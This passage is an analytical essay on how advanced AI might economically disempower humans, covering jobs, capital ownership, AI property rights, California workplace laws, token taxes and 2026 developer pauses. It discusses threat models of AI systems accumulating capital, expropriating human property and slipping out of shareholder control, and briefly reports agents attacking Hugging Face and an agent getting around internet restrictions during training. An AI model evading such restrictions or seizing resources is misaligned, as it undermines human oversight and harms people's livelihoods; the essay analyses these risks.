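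The results therefore weaken the case that humans will keep ordinary creative jobs, in which the customer sees only the finished product. They are much weaker evidence about care visits, because nobody in the experiment was buying company, and a lonely patient may want the visitor's company more than anything the visitor does.

About 88 per cent of participants enjoyed being designers at least moderately, and 92 per cent would have paid something to do the task rather than skip it, partly because they expected to earn money from the game. If AI took over such jobs, national income might rise while people lost work they would have chosen to do.

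### An economy of their own

In the worst case for human workers, AI firms and their owners would want nothing that people make, but people would still want things from one another. A former claims handler could cut a baker's hair and buy his bread with the money. AI bread might be far cheaper, but neither of them could buy it because they could not earn money from the AI firms, so the baker would not have to compete with it.

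Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*, reach a similar outcome with a model of exchange between unequal agents. In each round, every agent, human or AI, spends fixed fractions of its money on its own products and on those of others. Its long-run benefit is the money it ends up holding multiplied by the benefit it gets from each dollar it spends. Buying from others can therefore reduce an agent's long-run benefit, because the money may never come back.

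With only two agents, this makes trade hard. Suppose Anna gets a benefit of 1 per dollar from her own products and 1.5 from Ben's, and Ben spends everything he has on hers. If she buys only from herself, she ends up with all the money and a benefit of 1. If she buys only from Ben, they each hold half the money, and her benefit is half of 1.5, or 0.75. She does better by not trading unless Ben's products are worth at least twice as much to her as her own. The same applies to Ben, so they trade only if both can at least double their benefit per dollar by buying from the other.

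The case closest to the human economy has two powerful AI agents and two less capable people. Every buyer gets more for a dollar from either AI agent than from either person. The AI agents therefore have no reason to buy from the people, and a person who bought from the AI agents would gradually lose her money. In every equilibrium, the AI agents trade only with each other, as do the people. The people gain nothing from the superior AI, but they keep their own customers.

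Under comparative advantage, both sides can gain from trade however unequal they are, which seems to rule out a complete split between the two groups. The care worker finds customers by cutting her price until a dollar spent on her buys as much as a dollar spent on AI. But in Cai and colleagues' model each dollar buys a fixed benefit, so people can't make themselves worth hiring by charging less. The split depends on that assumption, which is most plausible where the price that would attract AI buyers is too low for anyone to live on.

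A real separation would probably be less complete, because some people would own shares in AI firms and could afford AI bread. The baker would lose those customers and couldn't win them back without matching the AI's price. His trade would be safest among people who had no income from AI.

The more basic objection is that the model includes money but no land or energy. The baker needs flour, which takes land to produce. Suppose a farmer can pay $1,000 a year to rent a hectare by selling wheat to people, while an energy company will pay $5,000 to cover it with solar panels for a data centre. The landlord would earn more from the energy company. The farmer and the baker may be as productive as ever and have plenty of customers, but they can't work without the field. The same company could also outbid the baker for the electricity that heats his oven.

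Restrepo argues that even then, total income from wages, land and other scarce resources would rise, because the AI economy would pay so much for scarce resources. But the increase would go to their owners. A farmer who owned his hectare could take the $5,000, or turn it down and go on feeding the baker, but one who rented would have to leave.

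## The case that humans can live on what they own

Optimists about ownership hope most people could end up like the farmer who owns his hectare and can live on the rent. People own the world's land, buildings and companies, either directly or through pension funds and governments. If machines made these assets far more productive, people could grow richer even if they lost every job.

### A comfortable retirement

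Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) gives the most detailed picture of such an economy. Hanson, an economist, imagines that AI arrives as "ems", short for emulations. Engineers scan a person's brain and run a model with the same connections on a computer. The em has that person's habits and skills, but a firm with enough computers can run a million copies of it. Ems typically run at 1,000 times human speed, according to Hanson's summary for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy.

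Copying drives wages down. As long as a job pays more than it costs to run an em, somebody gains by making another copy. Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware rental and utilities. Ordinary people can't compete at that wage, so they all have to retire.

Humans retire rich because they begin by owning most of the em economy. Ems spend much of their pay on computer rent, which goes to the computers' owners. Hanson thinks the economy could double every few weeks. Even if it doubled only once a month, $10,000 invested across the economy would become about $41 million in a year. The ems crowd into a few dense, hot cities and leave the rest of the Earth to humans, at least for a while.

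Hanson had called biological humans marginalised. In a 2016 review for Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan complained that Hanson's lurid language hid a very bright future for them. In a later Econlib exchange, Caplan asked whether anyone should feel bad for General Motors' majority shareholders because they don't assemble cars themselves.

Hanson suggests that ems might let people keep their wealth, because ems would rely on the same legal and financial systems as humans and many would have social ties to people. Caplan is much less confident, because ems would live through millennia in a single human year. He calculates that if each generation of ems had only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, the risk would be around 40 per cent per human year.

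That figure requires about a hundred em generations a year. If ems ran at 1,000 times human speed and a generation lasted 25 years, there would be 40 generations a year, and the risk of expropriation would be 18 per cent a year. Expropriation would still be more likely than not within four years. Hanson answers that he offered a reasonable hope, not a guarantee, and that he can say little about what would follow the em era, which might last only a year or two.

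### Firms that serve their shareholders

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a similar argument for ownership to Andrew Critch. In Critch's "production web" scenario, automated companies trade with one another until they use up what people need to live. Christiano asked at what point a company that served its shareholders would start using its resources against them.

Christiano accepts that competition would make such a company automate fully, trade quickly and reinvest heavily. But its shareholders would still decide what to do with the proceeds. If food or oxygen ran short, a program running the company for them would work as hard to secure those as to secure electricity. If it saw a disaster coming, it would tell the board. He suspects that the AI systems in the story simply have the wrong aims, which is a familiar problem even with a single AI system.

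Critch answers that the boards themselves would loosen their control. At first the program that runs a company meets the directors regularly and adjusts to their wishes. These meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell the program to stop holding them, even though it warns that it will then follow their wishes less closely. Every board would prefer that all companies kept the meetings, but a company that kept them while others didn't would fall behind, and competition law may stop the boards from making an agreement. Critch adds that tiny imperfections build up, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero.

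That multiplication fits a chain of decisions in which a single mistake ruins everything. With most business mistakes, such as buying the wrong steel, a company loses some money and its owners can find out why. Critch's point applies better to damage that nobody can undo, such as poisoning an aquifer. Share prices don't protect people from that kind of damage. A pension fund might own a small stake in a company that pollutes its members' drinking water, and the company's shares could still rise.

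Critch and Christiano both think that supporting humans would cost very little in the long run. Critch expects companies that ignore human needs to gain a large advantage early on, before people have agreed on any limits. Christiano thinks the advantage would be tiny, and worries more about insecure property rights and wars between blocs that save at different rates.

### The heirs of full automation

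Even if firms serve their shareholders faithfully, there may be very few of them. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, starts from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that the rich save more and earn higher returns, so wealth becomes ever more concentrated unless wars, spendthrift heirs or redistribution interrupt this.

Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as the rich accumulated capital, each extra unit earned less and workers became more valuable. Full automation would end this effect, because robots that need no workers would stay useful however many there were, and their owners' share of income would rise towards 100 per cent.

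In such an economy, wealth would increasingly belong to families that started rich, saved the most, bound their heirs to do the same and took the right amount of risk. Suppose an investment either triples or becomes worthless each year, with equal probability. It gains 50 per cent on average, but anyone who keeps putting everything into it will soon be ruined. Under the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, an investor would put a quarter of her wealth into it each year and keep the rest in cash. Her fortune would then grow by about 6 per cent a year in the long run. If everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, people who roughly follow this rule eventually own almost everything.

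Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right*, thinks this skips a long stage in which workers still earn something. As long as human work has some value, capital can take nearly all income only by growing without limit, so each new machine must earn more than it loses in value plus what savers demand for waiting. Albrecht suggests that AI hardware could lose 30 per cent of its value a year, mostly because better hardware replaces it, and that savers might want another 3 per cent. If new machines returned less than 33 per cent a year, capital would stop growing, perhaps with owners receiving 70 or 80 per cent of income.

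Albrecht's objection is good news for workers, but rapid depreciation is a danger for owners. If chips lose 30 per cent of their value each year, someone who starts with $100,000 worth, spends all the income from them and never buys replacements will have chips worth about $2,800 after ten years.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, accepts Trammell and Patel's arithmetic but finds it absurd to assume, as they do, that people will remain the main owners of capital, make sensible decisions among much cleverer minds and keep their property rights. If AI systems are allowed to own capital, Mowshowitz expects them to end up with all of it, because the best returns will go to AIs instructed to seek them. But people could instruct AIs too, and Trammell and Patel expect everyone with the same budget to get equally good AI investment advice. An AI investor might therefore not earn higher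 returns than a well-advised person, though it could still become richer than that person by spending less.

### Why landowners lost their lead

Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, argues that people would lose their dominant position even if everything stayed peaceful and lawful. He compares them to the landed aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, this small class controlled politics and owned most of the land, which was nearly all the capital there was. Factories and railways needed huge investments, so landowners seemed ideally placed to own them. Within 100 to 200 years, however, they had at most minor influence.

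Industrialists who started small overtook people who had inherited estates, partly because factories earned more than farmland and could expand much faster. The most valuable assets may change again in an AI economy, to computing power, AI systems or things nobody has thought of yet. Trammell and Patel agree that many people own the wrong assets. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and an ordinary house in Kansas City does not contribute to a robot factory's output.

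Millidge argues that people can't solve this problem by owning a little of everything through an index fund, because most growth in such periods comes from new firms, and stock-market indexes leave out start-ups. Some new firms also need so little outside money that their founders keep most of the shares. Trammell and Patel's figures support him, showing that private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent now. But people own these firms too, so the trend has only moved wealth between humans, from ordinary savers to founders and rich investors.

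Millidge's argument about information explains how AI systems could become rich themselves. A landlord can take everything a tenant produces only if she knows how much that is. Feudal landlords came close, because the yield of a field was easy to predict. A landlord who rented a site to an industrialist couldn't tell how much his factory would earn there, so he kept most of the gain. Similarly, an AI agent that borrowed at 10 per cent and earned 15 could reinvest the difference. Even if all human lenders acted together, they wouldn't know enough to charge each agent the most it could pay.

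This argument holds only if the agent can keep the money. If a person owns the agent, or the company it runs, she gets the five points. Trammell and Patel assume this when they describe future entrepreneurs as "pieces of capital, owned and passed down". The aristocrats lacked this protection because they didn't own the industrialists.

Millidge then argues that if the original owners lose even 1 per cent of the value to newcomers in each round of growth, their share shrinks geometrically. He thinks incumbents today probably capture less than half. The speed of the decline depends heavily on the size of the loss. Suppose owners keep what they have and lose only part of the new wealth. If they lose 1 per cent of it, their share takes about 138 doublings of the economy to halve, which is a thousand years at 10 per cent growth, compared with less than 18 years if they lose 50 per cent.

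His remaining argument is that owners might lose influence. Shareholders already have little power over managers, who know far more about the company and care more about what happens to it. Someone who owns a tiny part of thousands of companies has little reason to study any of them. AI managers would be even faster and better informed, so people might own everything on paper long after they had stopped directing it. Owning the AI agents doesn't answer this objection, because owners, like General Motors' shareholders, are in charge only as long as they can tell when something has gone wrong and replace the people responsible.

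Millidge expects a transition of decades or centuries in which people live much better than they do now, even as their share of the economy shrinks. He points out that the descendants of aristocrats have modern medicine and that many probably live better than powerful lords once did. He thinks people's long-term survival depends on how fiercely AI systems compete and how much their demand for resources overlaps with people's.

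### A smaller share of a larger total

Suppose people own 99 per cent of all capital and AI systems control the other 1 per cent. As with Bostrom's two kinds of agent, all capital earns 10 per cent a year, but people spend three percentage points of that return while the AI systems reinvest everything. The human share falls to 50 per cent after about 166 years. By then people own and spend about 76,000 times as much as they did at the start.

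If producers can make more of everything people need, this is a wonderful outcome. But suppose people also need land, which is in fixed supply, and its price rises in line with total wealth. By the time total wealth has grown about 151,000-fold, human wealth buys only half as much land as it did at the start. After 300 years people are about 650 million times richer, but they own only 2.4 per cent of total wealth, so they can afford about a fortieth as much land as they could at the start.

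The assumption about land prices is less extreme than it looks. Trammell and Patel estimate that about 5 per cent of world income goes to the owners of natural resources, much less than in the distant past. If that share stays constant while the economy doubles every seven years, the income from a fixed amount of land doubles just as fast. They expect the share to stay low for a long time, but to approach 100 per cent if solar panels and robot factories eventually fill the world.

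People could keep a much larger share of all capital by spending a slightly smaller fraction of what they own as they got richer. If they started with the same spending and raised it by 5 per cent a year, they would always own more than 97 per cent of all capital. After 166 years, they would still be spending about 3,300 times their initial amount. This supports Christiano's view that looking after people costs an economy very little.

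Such restraint doesn't help much against rising rents. A family whose rent starts at 1 per cent of its wealth and rises by 10 per cent a year runs out of money after about 110 years, even if it buys nothing else. Owning land does help, because a family that kept enough for its house and food could ignore the price of land. People also own the land at the start, so the rising rents would go to other people. The families most at risk would be those that held shares and rented their homes, or sold their land early for what seemed like a fortune.

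### How capital could leave human hands

The example starts with AI systems controlling 1 per cent of capital, but it isn't obvious how they would get it. Longreads' *To Whom Does the World Belong* (2024) noted that AI systems at the time couldn't own property, or accumulate and spend money.

Legislators could change this deliberately. Salib and Goldstein (2026) want AI systems to have some of the rights of corporations, including the rights to make contracts and hold property. Their models suggest that current law leaves humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does best by disempowering or destroying the other, whatever the other side does, even though the conflict would badly harm both. The proposed rights would give an AI system more to gain from peace.

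Capital could also come under AI control while people remained its legal owners. An AI-run company might reinvest its profits for decades because its shareholders never insisted on dividends. Trammell and Patel expect foundations and family trusts that spend slowly to receive a growing share of income. American foundations have to spend only 5 per cent of their assets a year, which would hardly slow their growth if returns were many times higher. Mowshowitz finds it funny that Trammell and Patel consider charitable trusts as a growing source of capital but not AIs. An AI could also manage such a trust, and if its instructions were to make the trust grow, there might be no living person with the right to spend the money.

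Theft and fraud are other possible routes. But Millidge sees little commercial reason to build agents that work for themselves, since customers want agents that serve them. He would use regulation to prevent the emergence of AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and cover their own costs. If that succeeded, most of the losses he describes would only move wealth from some people to others.

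### People with nothing to invest

A transfer of wealth can be disastrous for people left with none. According to Trammell and Patel, about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42 per cent held no shares in 2022. The richest 1 per cent own 54 per cent of the public shares held by American households, and the poorer half own 1 per cent.

If all income came from capital and Americans received it in proportion to those shareholdings, the average person in the poorer half would get 2 per cent of the national average income. Her income would reach today's average only after the economy had grown 50-fold, which would take 41 years at 10 per cent a year. People with no shares would receive nothing, however fast the economy grew.

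Poor countries face a similar problem. They have been catching up with rich ones by importing machines and methods that make cheap labour more productive. Once labour no longer matters, Trammell and Patel expect their relative incomes to depend on how much capital they started with. Natural resources would help only a few of them. Even if the world's poorest countries owned every mine and oil field, they would receive about 5 per cent of world income. Foreigners also own about half of South Africa's natural resources.

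The argument from ownership therefore doesn't apply to people who own nothing. They would need charity or tax-funded transfers. Mowshowitz stresses that supporting them would cost a tiny part of such a rich economy, but also that they would have no leverage to demand it.

### Whether property outlasts usefulness

People who do own enough would still have to hope that AI systems respected their property claims. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares relying on human property law in this situation to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card in crayon and waving it at the sea.

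Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, disagrees. He asks why the other 49 American states don't seize Alaska's wealth, which he puts at roughly $1 trillion. They could amend the constitution and would easily win a war. In his view, they don't mainly because everyone else would wonder who was next, and would stop working and investing. He argues that AI systems with their own property would have the same reason not to rob humans, even if humans no longer did anything useful. This makes his case broader than Salib and Goldstein's, which he says assumes that AIs will want to buy human labour.

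Some history supports him. The Bolsheviks nationalised industry, took crops from peasants and abolished private trade between 1918 and 1921. The results were so bad that Lenin retreated within a few years. British rulers in India had overwhelming power but didn't confiscate everything, and some royal houses kept their lands until 1948. People who lived on inherited wealth without working also stayed rich through more than a century of industrial competition, which weakens Millidge's comparison. According to Pacific Standard's *The Dead Are Wealthier Than the Living*, the Great Depression and the world wars dealt them a "mortal blow".

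The Cherokee are a more troubling example. They had treaties with the United States and had taken up the modern farming that Thomas Jefferson's policy encouraged. Andrew Jackson's administration took their land anyway and sent them to Oklahoma. Assadi argues that this hurt Americans, because other tribes became less willing to trust their offers. But it didn't make settlers afraid that the government would take their farms too. Expropriation frightens only those who think they could be next, and AI systems might see a clear line between humans and themselves. Assadi accepts that total expropriation may have benefited the colonists in Tasmania, who killed much of the native population and deported most of the survivors.

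Pensioners may be the closest modern parallel, since they own a great deal and do little paid work. But they vote, and the workers who might rob them expect to retire one day. Hanson's ems, unlike software that never retires, would have a similar reason to protect slow owners, because ems become inflexible after perhaps a century of subjective experience and retire to slower speeds themselves.

Trammell and Patel suggest that people could keep some power because they can cause destruction, for example with biological weapons. A reader of their essay objects that such weapons mostly endanger other humans, and that if the threat worked, a state run by machines would have a motive to reduce the human population.

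Assadi says his argument fails if a single AI system gets far ahead of all the others, because no rival could threaten it, or if AI systems can coordinate perfectly, because they wouldn't need property rights to keep the peace among themselves. He thinks AI will probably develop gradually enough to avoid both, and puts the chance of a runaway improvement in software at 5 to 10 per cent.

His proposal also has a drawback, because AI systems that can own property can accumulate it. Suppose the proposal cut the risk of expropriation from 1 per cent a year to 0.1 per cent. Over 166 years, people's chance of keeping their property would rise from 19 to 85 per cent, but their share of capital in the earlier example would fall to half. People who mainly wanted security and comfort would probably accept that. Those who wanted humanity to keep directing the economy might not, though a larger share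 would help them only if they could still control the firms they owned.

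## The case that law and agreement can restrain competition

People can live on their property only if courts enforce their claims to it, and people who own nothing need a government to provide for them. Lawmakers can also change how firms compete. In Critch's story, company boards stop meeting their AI managers because each board fears a rival that has already stopped. If the law required every company to hold these meetings, no company would fall behind by holding them.

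Suppose a machine can process an insurance claim for $2 and human approval adds $10. A firm that keeps its reviewers has to charge at least $12, and it loses business to a firm that drops them. If the law required a person to approve every claim, both firms would have to charge at least $12. Insurers and their customers would pay for this, but keeping reviewers would no longer put a firm at a disadvantage.

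Such a rule protects people only where it applies and is enforced. An insurer may send its claims to a country without the rule, and a firm that expects no inspection can save $10 a claim by cheating.

### Decisions that need a person

On 30 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act". From July 2027, employers in the state may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire an employee. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer that relies mainly on such a system must have a person corroborate the decision, using the system's data or other evidence such as personnel files or witness interviews. If the reviewer can't corroborate the decision, or finds the system's output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use that output.

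Software that reads timecards might flag an employee as chronically absent. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* explains that if a reviewer finds she was on protected leave, the employer can't use that flag to fire her.

The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper review takes a manager three hours at $60 an hour, skipping it saves $180, so the penalty alone deters an employer only if the state catches more than 36 per cent of violations. A lawsuit could cost far more, since the law also allows punitive damages and lawyers' fees. Once it is clear that an employer used an automated system, the employer has to prove that it complied or did not rely mainly on the system.

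Newsom had vetoed a broader bill a year earlier. Elletson (2025), in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, quotes his complaint that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using even harmless tools. The vetoed bill covered hiring, promotion and job assignments as well as firing, and protected contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. Legislators narrowed the 2026 bill further as it went through by removing workers' right to sue for damages, which left enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show.

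California's law bars a company from relying on AI to fire a claims handler, but a manager who decides for herself to replace the whole department with software does not break it. Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers* draws the same distinction. The law costs an autonomous firm nothing because it has no employees to discipline, while a staffed firm has to pay for reviews. The difference is small. If a firm disciplines one employee in ten each year and each review costs $180, the law adds an average of $18 a year per employee.

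Another new law, SB 951, deals directly with the replacement of workers but only requires employers to disclose it. California employers must already give 60 days' notice before laying off 50 or more people within 30 days. From January 2027, if AI or other automation is a substantial cause, the notice must also list the jobs affected, the functions being automated and the type of technology. The state will publish quarterly reports on these layoffs, according to Mondaq's *Three New California AI Statutes*. A firm that cut 40 jobs a month would stay below the threshold. Even so, voters could learn about automation layoffs from the reports while workers still have some leverage.

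Laws that reserve a task for people protect paid work more directly. PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human* describes AB 1979, which bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement. A clinic therefore can't drop its last doctor, however cheap the software becomes. But it may need fewer doctors if software prepares each case and a doctor can approve it in a fifth of the time. The value of that approval depends on whether the doctor can still catch errors, and on who is liable for errors nobody checked for. In some markets, lawmakers could instead protect slow humans by changing trading rules so that traders earn nothing from being faster.

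### Taxing machine work

Reserving decisions for people raises no money, and governments would need more of it if wages disappeared. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, cite a formula from Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a government can raise by taxing work, as a share of GDP:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income, and ε measures how sharply the amount of taxed work falls as the tax rises. With ε at 0.5, the limit is 46 per cent of GDP if workers receive 60 per cent of all income, and 9.5 per cent of GDP if they receive 10 per cent.

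Irwin and colleagues want researchers to study a token tax, a surcharge on the text that AI models process for paying customers. At a rate of 10 per cent, an AI company that billed a customer $1 would owe the government 10 cents. The tax would go to the country where the customer is, so a company couldn't avoid it by moving its data centres, and countries without AI companies would still receive revenue.

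The proposal exempts sales from one business to another, because taxing them might discourage investment. An insurer could therefore replace its claims handlers with AI and pay no token tax on the software. Irwin and colleagues also present robot taxes as a way to remove firms' tax incentive to choose machines over people, but the exemption leaves that incentive in place. Removing the exemption would make little difference where machines are much cheaper than people. If a handler costs $30 a claim and the software costs $2, a 10 per cent tax raises the software's cost to $2.20, and the tax would have to reach 1,400 per cent to make the two cost the same.

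A token tax is therefore mainly a way to raise money. Paying 100 million adults $10,000 a year would cost a government $1 trillion annually. A 10 per cent token tax would raise that much only if consumers spent $10 trillion a year on AI services, about a third of current American GDP.

Collecting the tax is also difficult. AI companies know how many tokens their models have used but tax officials don't, so Irwin and colleagues suggest that cloud computing companies keep independent counts. If that failed, officials would charge a standard amount for each type of model, much as Norway has used standard prices to tax oil. As a last resort, auditors would get access to the model itself. But researchers haven't solved the technical problems with the first two methods, so at present every audit would need that access. A company that runs a downloadable model on its own hardware could escape the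 counting, and the tax would then favour the firms best at avoiding it.

An alternative is to tax computing operations. Irwin and colleagues object that if a developer made its model twice as efficient, the tax would halve even though the model replaced just as much human work. Their own tax has a similar weakness. It is a percentage of the customer's bill, so if competition led developers to pass the savings on, the revenue would halve too.

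### Owning a share of the machines

A government could also own part of the capital through a state investment fund and pay the income to its citizens. Irwin and colleagues mention such AI sovereign wealth funds as a possible supplement to token taxes.

Suppose all income came from capital and a public fund owned 20 per cent of that capital. If the fund credited its income equally to everyone, a person with no shares would get 20 per cent of the average income. If the economy grew 10 per cent a year, her income would match today's average after about 17 years. She could not take all of it in cash, because the fund would have to reinvest as large a part of its earnings as private owners did to keep its share of the economy from shrinking.

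Neither the fund nor a basic income paid from taxes would stop a company from replacing its staff. Both would protect people's claims on output but leave paid work to the market. A fund could also vote its shares, which a tax office can't do, so it might preserve some human influence over what firms make, though that influence would belong to whoever controlled the fund.

### Companies that AI agents run

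Taxes and fines work only if officials can find somebody to charge. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, point out that this is hard when AI agents copy themselves, split tasks among several companies' models and vanish once a job is done. They propose a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", which people would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, sign contracts, sue and be sued. Existing corporate law assumes human managers, and Delaware requires a company's directors to be natural persons.

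A public registry would list each A-corp and its owners. The A-corp's AI manager would hold a digital key and could issue limited permissions to other agents, such as the right to spend up to $100. A bank or supplier would check the permission before dealing with the agent. If something went wrong, investigators could trace the action through the A-corp to its owners. Arbel and colleagues expect a working registry to create demand for A-corps, because trading partners want to be able to recover their losses. But they don't think the market alone would bring in enough firms, partly because some customers prefer not to know whom they are dealing with. They want the law eventually to require registration for any agent that acts in public, and to penalise businesses that don't check.

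They also expect competition to help. An AI manager needs money and computing power to pursue its goals, so it has a reason to avoid fines and to keep its key away from agents with other aims. A-corps that are careless about either will lose their assets and fail. The survivors should behave like single agents that respond to legal penalties, whether or not the AI systems inside them care about the law.

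This selection favours A-corps that avoid losses, which isn't always the same as avoiding harm. Arbel and colleagues would limit owners' liability to what they had invested. Suppose an A-corp with $100,000 can earn $40,000 from a scheme that has a one in ten chance of causing $5 million of damage. The expected damage is $500,000, but the A-corp can lose at most the $140,000 it would then have. Its expected loss is therefore $14,000, less than the $40,000 it earns, so the scheme is profitable. Courts can make owners pay more if a company has too little capital for its risks, and Arbel and colleagues are open to unlimited liability if it proves necessary. Compulsory insurance might also work.

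The penalties also depend on the AI manager having something to lose. If its aims differ from the owner's, the owner could take all the profits as dividends, leaving the manager with no reason to protect them. Arbel and colleagues suggest that owners might pay successful managers a kind of salary by letting them use some of the company's assets for their own goals. Some capital would then pass out of human control, even though people still owned the company.

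An insurer would probably be more willing to hire an autonomous firm that it could sue, so A-corps might speed up the replacement of claims handlers. Arbel and colleagues consider the objection that A-corps would hasten gradual disempowerment. They reply that AI will take over much of the economy anyway, and that without A-corps the profits may well go to a few AI companies. Governments could tax A-corps and give the money to displaced workers or to everyone. Such taxes might also do less economic harm than taxes on people, who may work less when they keep less of their pay.

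### When a state no longer needs its citizens

All these payments would come from a government that no longer depended on its citizens' work. Kulveit and colleagues fear that such a government would have less reason to look after its citizens. Irwin and colleagues compare it to a rentier state, which lives mainly on income from oil or other resources. They cite Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, where they claim most citizens live in abject poverty. They conclude that governments should pass robot taxes soon, before they lose the incentive.

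The claim about poverty is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments use oil money to pay for citizens' schools, health care and public sector jobs. Saudi citizens, however, have little say in how they are governed. A government that doesn't need its people's taxes may therefore still keep them comfortable, perhaps to discourage dissent. In terms of the three losses, these citizens have claims on output but little influence, which is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment than to destitution.

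Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in the late 1960s, and it has remained one. It put much of the revenue into a public fund that elected governments oversee. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil money, and politicians who want to reduce the dividend have to face those residents at elections. It seems to matter that Norway's democratic institutions came before its oil. Today's democracies would likewise enter an AI economy with parliaments, courts and tax offices already in place.

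However, most Norwegians still work and pay taxes, and the state needs them as nurses, soldiers and engineers. A strike would hurt the government even while oil money was coming in. Nobody has yet seen a democracy whose citizens had no economic leverage, so Norway's success is weak evidence of how one would fare. Alaska's dividend has usually been between $1,000 and $2,000 a year, far too little to replace a wage.

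Arbel and colleagues answer that people would still have the vote. Voters could ban AI from critical sectors, or let an A-corp grow only if it had a good record. The California laws give this reply some support, because elected politicians passed them even though employers had good commercial reasons to automate. But California's voters were also workers whom the state's economy needed.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that voting could continue after it stopped mattering. Officials would come to see human deliberation as slow and expensive and hand more decisions to AI. Experts would leave or lose their skills, and eventually nobody in government could challenge an AI recommendation. In Sahoo's simulation, this shift becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years, or after 25 to 35 years if people have formal ways to contest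 decisions.

Those figures come from an invented system of equations rather than observations of any government, so they are no guide to the timing. The mechanism is plausible, though, and it suggests what to watch for, such as whether officials ever reject an AI recommendation and can explain why. Sahoo proposes that people keep making some important decisions, even where machines would be faster, so that they stay able to make them. Sahoo also proposes a protected budget for prevention work, which governments couldn't spend on anything else in a crisis. A government that feared falling behind other countries would be under pressure to drop both measures, much as a company would.

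### Restraint among AI developers in 2026

The companies that build AI faced this kind of pressure in 2026. In February, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The policy therefore doesn't require a pause when competitors are close, which is when a company is most tempted to neglect safety. If every developer made the same promise and none was clearly ahead, nobody would pause, even if they all thought they should.

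Yet both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their work later in the year. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It announced a wider pause in September, when an agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. These pauses show that a company in a competitive industry can hold back voluntarily. But they followed failures of control that could have led to lawsuits or regulation, so the companies had self-interested reasons to stop.

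Short pauses also set a developer back fairly little. If its systems doubled in capability every four months, a two-week pause would leave them about 8 per cent less capable than they would otherwise have been, and a six-month pause about 65 per cent less capable. The 2026 pauses are therefore weak evidence that a company would accept a long one while its rivals carried on.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for restraint across the industry in a September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development between companies, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match that commitment. A company can admit evaluators on its own, but coordinating the pace of development requires its competitors to agree,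 and an agreement to slow down could break competition law.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, doesn't fill this gap. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the agreement is voluntary. The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangers such as hacking and biological threats, and to have an internal team check that the controls work. An outside auditor will also assess the controls, and a board committee will oversee the arrangement.

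Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a single method of testing. Each company could therefore look for a lenient auditor, and a company that saved money on its checks would risk little except its reputation. The accord may still make failures easier to find if the auditors are good, but it does not limit how fast the companies develop AI.

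According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the president described this approach as corporate "self-policing". He refused to slow development, and on 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and keep the United States in the lead. The force has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Newsom signed California's workplace laws the day after the accord. According to CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*, he thought the state had to do more because federal leadership was absent.

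A government that wants to lead in AI, like a company, has a reason not to slow down alone, and it can also pressure other governments. When European countries taxed digital services, the United States threatened them with tariffs. Irwin and colleagues expect similar resistance to token taxes and suggest that groups of countries adopt them together. They note that the European Union passed its privacy and AI laws despite American opposition. Those laws show that a government with a large market can set terms for companies that want to sell there, which is easier than persuading a rival power to develop AI more slowly.

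The events of 2026 also concern how companies develop AI, not how employers use it. Even if every developer stopped training new models tomorrow, the claims company could keep replacing staff with the models it already had. The accord's controls cover hacking and weapons, not jobs. Voluntary restraint would probably be harder to achieve among employers, because there are millions of them and only a handful of leading AI developers. Replacing a worker also rarely causes the kind of alarming incident that led OpenAI to pause. Legislation may be easier, because governments already regulate hiring and firing, and many employers, such as hospitals, can't move away from the people they serve.

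## How much the speed gap matters

A law that requires a person to take part in a decision slows that decision to a human pace. How much this matters depends on how fast everything else could go. Transistors switch roughly a billion times a second, while neurons fire about a hundred times a second, a ratio of about 10 million. Critch considers it possible that digital minds will eventually run that much faster than people, who would then look to them the way plants or rocks look to us. In the second a person took to answer a question, such a mind would experience about 116 days.

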